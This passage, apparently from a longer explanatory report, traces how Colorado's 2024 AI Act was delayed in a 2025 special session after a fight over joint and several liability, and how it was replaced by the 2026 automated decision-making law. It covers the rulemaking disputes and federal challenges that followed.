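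He also won approval for a new liability clause, then asked the Senate to remove it so that he could keep negotiating. Senators agreed 35–0. Baisley tried to replace the whole bill with his repeal and lost 13–22. The journal lists Rodriguez as voting for the repeal with all 12 Republicans, which must be a mistake.

Later that night, senior Democrats told their colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. Colorado Newsline, in a report republished by the Alamosa Citizen, said the deal would have simplified the disclosures further, let consumers correct their information and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Rodriguez told reporters there was "no deal yet". Representatives of the largest technology companies complained to The Colorado Sun that the negotiators had excluded them. The House gave HB 25B-1008 preliminary approval the same night, in case the deal failed.

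### The liability clause

Joint and several liability lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible. Whoever pays can then seek the others' shares from them. Under Colorado's general rule, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault.

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks down older people. A rejected applicant sues under existing discrimination law and wins $100,000. The court assigns 70 percent of the fault to the employer and 30 percent to the developer, so under the general rule the employer owes $70,000 and the developer owes $30,000. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicant collects only $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover $70,000 from the employer. If the employer is bankrupt, the developer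 bears that loss instead of the applicant. Likewise, the employer may have to cover the developer's $30,000 if the developer can't pay.

The example assumes the developer is liable. The clause's biggest practical effect might have been to make developers liable at all, because discrimination law mainly holds the employer responsible for hiring decisions. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *ACTION ALERT* (2025) objected to this liability, arguing that developers don't deal with applicants or have the data to judge whether an employer has discriminated.

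The introduced bill gave developers safe harbors from joint liability. To qualify, a developer had to prove that the deployer's misuse of the system caused the violation, and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. The developer also had to show either that it did not intend the misuse and could not have foreseen it, or that it had specifically prohibited the misuse. The safe harbors would not have helped the developer in the example, because the employer used the software as intended.

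Sunday's amendment replaced the safe harbors with three conditions for joint liability: (1) the deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose, (2) the deployer used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably have anticipated, and (3) the deployer's own data, reflecting its independent judgment, did not materially alter the output. All three had to hold, because the Senate's journal joins them with "and". *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, published by the chamber-owned news site The Sum & Substance (also known as TSS Colorado), has "or" instead, which would make any one of them enough.

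The amendment was therefore better for developers in some cases and worse in others. If the employer had skewed the rankings with its own past hiring choices, the developer could have escaped joint liability under the amendment. Under the introduced bill, it could have done so only if a court considered the employer's conduct to be misuse. The amendment was worse for a developer that prohibited a use but could see that customers would try it anyway. The safe harbors protected such a developer if it had taken all reasonable steps, but under the amendment it could still have been liable.

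### Two accounts of the collapse

By Monday morning the deal was failing. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". He said the industry had changed course "overnight". Titone also said that technology companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make".

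Business groups blamed the clause itself. In its alert that day, the chamber urged people to tell their senators to oppose a bill it called "harmful". Furman said the proposal would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system, raising legal risks for every business and discouraging AI development. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, said the deal "fell short".

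Some public bodies were also uneasy. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer of the governor's Office of Information Technology, had testified on Thursday that joint liability could expose the state to "substantial legal liability" if a vendor's system caused harm. Associations of school boards and school executives welcomed the eventual delay, saying schools couldn't afford to comply by February, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Rodriguez, however, counted educators among the deal's supporters.

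Both sides agree that liability ended the deal, but differ mainly over whether the objection was reasonable. Rodriguez's "overnight" claim is hard to accept. At Thursday's hearing, he had asked Adams Price, chairman of the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if a customer used its unmodified system as intended and it caused harm. Price said someone should be liable, but not both companies jointly. The largest companies also complained on Sunday night that they had no part in the talks, so they probably never accepted the deal. The negotiators did not release the deal's terms that night, so it is unclear how closely the liability clause resembled the one Rodriguez had just withdrawn.

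### What 150 lobbyists can show

More than 100 companies and organizations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, according to Axios Denver's count from state records, which Simon quotes in *Colorado's AI Act*. Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology executives each hired several.

Lobbyists registered on both sides of the bill. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) lists lobbyists for the ACLU of Colorado, who supported the bill, and for Amazon and AT&T, who had registered on the first day as "monitoring" it. But Bzdek (2025), in the newspaper column *The big winner of the special session*, attributed all 150 lobbyists to technology companies and noted that they outnumbered the state's 100 legislators.

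The count shows that the bill mattered to a wide range of organizations, and more than 100 is a lot for a six-day session, though not unheard of. Axios (2026) later found that more than 200 organizations had hired lobbyists to track one worker-safety bill in the 2026 session, and that nine other bills had each drawn more than 100. A count of lobbyists also can't show how much each client spent, whom the lobbyists met or whether they changed a vote. Legislators' own accounts are somewhat better evidence of that. Senator Julie Gonzales, a Democrat, said all 35 senators had felt the "stunning brunt" of the lobbying, but she named no company and identified no vote that the lobbying had changed.

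### The delay to June 30, 2026

On Monday afternoon Rodriguez replaced the entire text of SB 25B-004, including its disclosure rules and liability clause, with a delay. The version that left the Senate, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), changes "February 1, 2026" to "June 30, 2026" throughout the 2024 Act and alters nothing else of substance. The bill kept its title about increasing transparency. Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* mistakenly calls the enacted law the "AI Sunshine Act", a name from the text that Rodriguez had removed.

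Titone took her name off the bill that night, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road". In May she had blocked a similar delay by speaking at length. This time she urged the House to vote no, but it passed the bill 48–14 on Tuesday, August 26, with Democrats casting 12 of the 14 votes against. The Senate had passed it 32–2 on Monday and passed it again, 29–3, after the House amended it. Baisley and all four sponsors of HB 25B-1008 are listed as sponsors of the final act.

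Simon argues that this was no victory for the technology industry, because the 2024 Act survived intact and Rodriguez had already offered a three-month delay. Simon is right about the text of the law, but Rodriguez had offered that delay as part of a replacement with new liability rules. The industry got a longer delay without accepting any of those rules. Polis and technology leaders had hoped for this outcome, according to The Colorado Sun, although HB 25B-1008 would have given them until October.

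Polis signed the bill on August 28. The new date fell after the 2026 regular session ended, so legislators had one full session to rewrite the law before it took effect.

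## The 2026 law that replaced it

The August delay gave legislators until June 30, 2026, to rewrite the 2024 Act, but Polis wanted people outside the legislature to write the first draft. In a letter dated October 13, 2025, he convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, which included no elected officials.

### The working group

The 2024 task force included four lawmakers and some lobbyists among its 26 members. The new group had neither, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* (2025), which counted 19 members plus two nonvoting members. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) counted 18, drawn from AI developers, organizations that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups.

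Only five people served on both bodies. One was Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, so organizations that lobby were still represented, even if not by their lobbyists. The chamber had also proposed much of the format. In August it had asked for a working group with a mediator, and the new group had a professional facilitator. In his letter to members, Polis told them to look at other states' laws, including California's, and repeated his view that "Colorado should not go it alone".

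The group met in private for five months, often with business and technology members on one side and civil rights and labor members on the other, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Adam Burrows, co-founder of the investment firm Range Ventures, and Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project, an advocacy group, acted as go-betweens. Burrows said in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) that liability and enforcement had taken hundreds of hours. Members put off the final vote several times, partly over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers entirely. Because the meetings were closed, there is little public evidence of who proposed which provision.

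On March 17, 2026, Polis announced a "unanimous agreement". Every member had voted yes, but Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that nearly all of them had asked for "targeted revisions", and not necessarily the same ones. Burrows was one of the few who accepted the draft as written.

The proposal dropped the 2024 Act's risk programs and impact assessments. Companies would instead have to tell people when they used automated tools for important decisions, explain unfavorable results, and offer corrections and human review. Courts would divide liability between developers and deployers according to fault, which avoided the joint liability that had ended the August negotiations.

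Furman was especially pleased with the liability rule and the bar on new private lawsuits. Burrows called the 2024 Act's requirements "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". Roger Gose, technology director of the Garfield County school district, said smaller districts had lacked the staff to comply with them. On the consumer side, Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project thought the proposal was real progress on accountability. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, also a member of the group, said the proposal's path through the legislature was "clear as mud".

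### Federal pressure and the xAI lawsuit

In December 2025, while the group was still meeting, President Trump issued an executive order that criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. It singled out Colorado's law, which it described as requiring companies to alter truthful AI outputs. Government Technology pointed out that no Colorado law contained such language.

In April 2026, after the group had published its proposal, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department announced on April 24 that it was intervening on xAI's side, and on April 27 a federal court suspended enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes the court's action as a temporary restraining order, while Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes a stay. According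 to Arnold & Porter, the court did not rule on the merits and acted because a new law would probably replace the old one. Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the 2024 Act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

xAI's lawsuit can't have caused the switch from risk management to disclosure, because the working group had published that change before the suit. The executive order came early enough to affect the talks, and The Sum & Substance reported that members were following national policy. But the main concession predated the order. In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to move away from proactive disclosure. Rodriguez's bills of April and August 2025 then dropped the duty of reasonable care, and the August bill also left out impact assessments.

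Federal pressure may still have made legislators more willing to pass the bill quickly. Palantir, a large software company that had cited the state's AI rules as a concern, may have added to that willingness by deciding to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February. But legislators already had a June 30 deadline, and the sponsors mentioned neither the federal government nor the lawsuit in their press statements when the bill passed. If Arnold & Porter's account of the court's reasoning is right, the influence ran at least partly the other way, because the plan to replace the old law helped stop its enforcement.

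### How the bill passed

Rodriguez had not yet read the proposal when Polis announced it. He told The Colorado Sun that "the devil's in the details" and that he wanted a law with teeth. His priorities were that people know about a decision and can correct mistakes.

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, in the last two weeks of the session. He and Senate President James Coleman were the Senate prime sponsors. The House prime sponsors were Majority Leader Monica Duran, who had managed the attempted delay on the House floor a year earlier, and Assistant Majority Leader Jennifer Bacon, a sponsor of Rodriguez's August bill. All four were Democrats. The introduced text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, lists the same nonpartisan drafter as the 2024 bill, Josh Schultz.

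The official history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), records almost no opposition:

| Date | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Senate Business, Labor, and Technology Committee | 5–0 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| May 7 | Senate, final passage | 34–1 |
| May 8 | House Judiciary Committee | 11–0 |
| May 8 | House Appropriations Committee | 10–1 |
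| May 9 | House, final passage | 57–6 |
| May 12 | Senate, repassage with House amendments | 34–1 |

Many of Rodriguez's former opponents co-sponsored the 2026 bill, including Mark Baisley, who had tried to repeal the 2024 Act, and all four sponsors of the rival bill from August. Jeff Bridges, whom Rodriguez had removed from the Appropriations Committee to save his own bill, also co-sponsored the 2026 bill.

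Titone and Rutinel were no longer prime sponsors, but both co-sponsored the bill, and FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists them among the 57 representatives who voted for it. Titone also seconded the motion that sent it to the House floor, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026). In March, she had told The Colorado Sun that the proposal was "a meaningful step forward", but only if the bill stayed on course, and that the group's yes votes came with "many caveats". The evidence for Rutinel's support is his vote and co-sponsorship.

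Furman and Gose had both asked legislators not to change the proposal much, and legislators kept most of it. The signed law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, repeats phrases that reporters quoted from the March draft, including the "simple-to-follow process" for requesting information and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". It also keeps the draft's division of fault, its list of seven areas covered, and the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce the notice and review duties. This is good evidence that much of the 2026 Act's wording came from the working group, though it doesn't show which members wrote it.

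Two of the changes were significant, and both made the law stricter on companies. The March draft gave companies 90 days after a notice to fix a violation, while the Act gives them 60, under a provision that expires in 2030. The draft did not regulate contracts between developers and deployers, but the Act voids clauses that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination onto the other. Without that ban, a large software vendor could have made its customers agree to pay its share of any judgment.

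The House may have strengthened the ban. The summary in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* limits it to liability arising "solely" from a company's own actions, but the final text doesn't include "solely." The Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes the bill only as enacting "many" of the group's recommendations.

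Polis signed the replacement bill on May 14. Rodriguez said of the 2024 Act that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

### One job applicant under both laws

At the signing, Coleman recalled applying for a job under the name Rashad and hearing nothing. Two weeks later he applied again as James and got the job. He wanted to make sure technology didn't discriminate in the same way.

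Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies to a Denver company with 200 employees. The company scores applicants with purchased software, and a manager rejects her after seeing her low score. Both laws cover the decision because the score helped determine the outcome.

| Stage | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before she applies | employer and developer owe reasonable care; employer runs a risk program and assesses the system every year | none of these duties; developer supplies instructions, known risks and categories of training data |
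| When she applies | notice with a description of the system | notice that the employer uses such technology, for example through a prominent link near the application form |
| After the rejection | main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; details of the product and data if she asks |
| If her data is wrong | opportunity to correct it | instructions for correcting it |
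| If she wants another look | appeal, with human review where technically feasible | human review and reconsideration where commercially reasonable |
| If the employer discovers discrimination | report to the attorney general within 90 days | no duty to report |

Her biggest loss is in the first row. Under the 2024 Act, the company would have had to check its software for age bias before she applied. Under the 2026 Act, it can wait for someone to complain, and she may not know enough to do so because she can't tell from one low score how the software treats older applicants in general.

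Her explanation may also be less useful. The 2024 Act required it to include the main reasons for the rejection. The 2026 Act expressly requires only a description of the decision and the software's role in it, even though Rodriguez and Bacon both said people deserve to know "what criteria went into that decision". The attorney general's rules could require more detail.

If the software relied on a record that wrongly shows she left her last job after three months, she can have the record corrected. She can't demand that the score itself be corrected, because the Act excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She can also ask for human review, where the new law is stricter in one respect, because the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. An employer with thousands of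 applicants may argue that such reviews are not commercially reasonable.

If the company never sends her a notice, she can't sue over it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as under the 2024 Act. If he thinks the company can fix a violation, he must usually offer it 60 days to do so, but not if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Arnold & Porter puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new work in 2026–27, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee.

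She can still sue for age discrimination under existing state law, and the 2026 Act adds that a developer may be liable as well as a deployer. The court divides the damages between them according to fault. The Act creates no new joint and several liability, so if the employer is bankrupt, she will normally collect only the developer's share. If the employer had used the software in a way the developer never intended or marketed, the developer would owe nothing under this provision.

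The 2026 Act also differs in scope. Its main term, automated decision-making technology, covers any computation on personal data that helps someone make a decision about a person, so it can include older scoring tools not usually called AI. But the Act covers fewer kinds of decision, since it drops legal services. It exempts fraud prevention, which addresses the bankers' complaint of May 2025. Hospitals and insurers get broad exemptions for their main business, though not for hiring. Small companies get no exemption, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, but they have far fewer duties than under the 2024 law.

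### The draft rules and the dispute over them

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to write rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027. The attorney general may also clarify when software "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether most of the law applies. To meet that standard, the software's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it.

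Weiser's first draft, of August 11, offered a low and a high threshold for what counts as more than trivial, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The choice could matter a great deal to employers whose managers look at a score but say they base decisions mainly on interviews. After a round of comments, Weiser issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The draft also covered a separate new law on chatbots.

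The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Weiser that the revised draft was better but still went beyond the statute. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date companies must comply or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked for an analysis of compliance costs and a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. Technology, banking and other business groups raised similar concerns about timing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

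The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted stronger rules. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed joint comments, and EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing. So the two sides had accepted a compromise on the statute's general wording and were, in effect, using the rules to dispute what it meant. No final rules appear to have come out by early December 2026.

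The federal government has objected to the new law too. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that used the 2024 Act as an example of states forcing "ideological bias" into AI models. The legislature had already voted to repeal that law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. But the commission also said that the 2026 Act "poses many of the same concerns". It argues that liability pushes developers to alter their models' outputs in ways that may violate the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and that federal law may therefore override the state's. Since the liability in the 2026 Act rests on existing anti-discrimination law, the argument could apply well beyond AI legislation.

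The status of xAI's case is less clear. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that the case was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended. The suspension dates from April, before the 2026 Act existed, and applied to the 2024 Act. It may still have had some purpose in October, because the clause repealing the 2024 Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Read literally, this left the old duties formally in force from June 30, 2026, although Weiser had said he wouldn't enforce them and no company has had to comply in practice. From January, xAI would have little left to challenge unless it redirected its case at the 2026 Act.

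Polis and Weiser both leave office that month. In October, Weiser tried to reassure companies by saying he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapted to the new law. The chamber objected that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement decisions, and the next attorney general will make nearly all of them.
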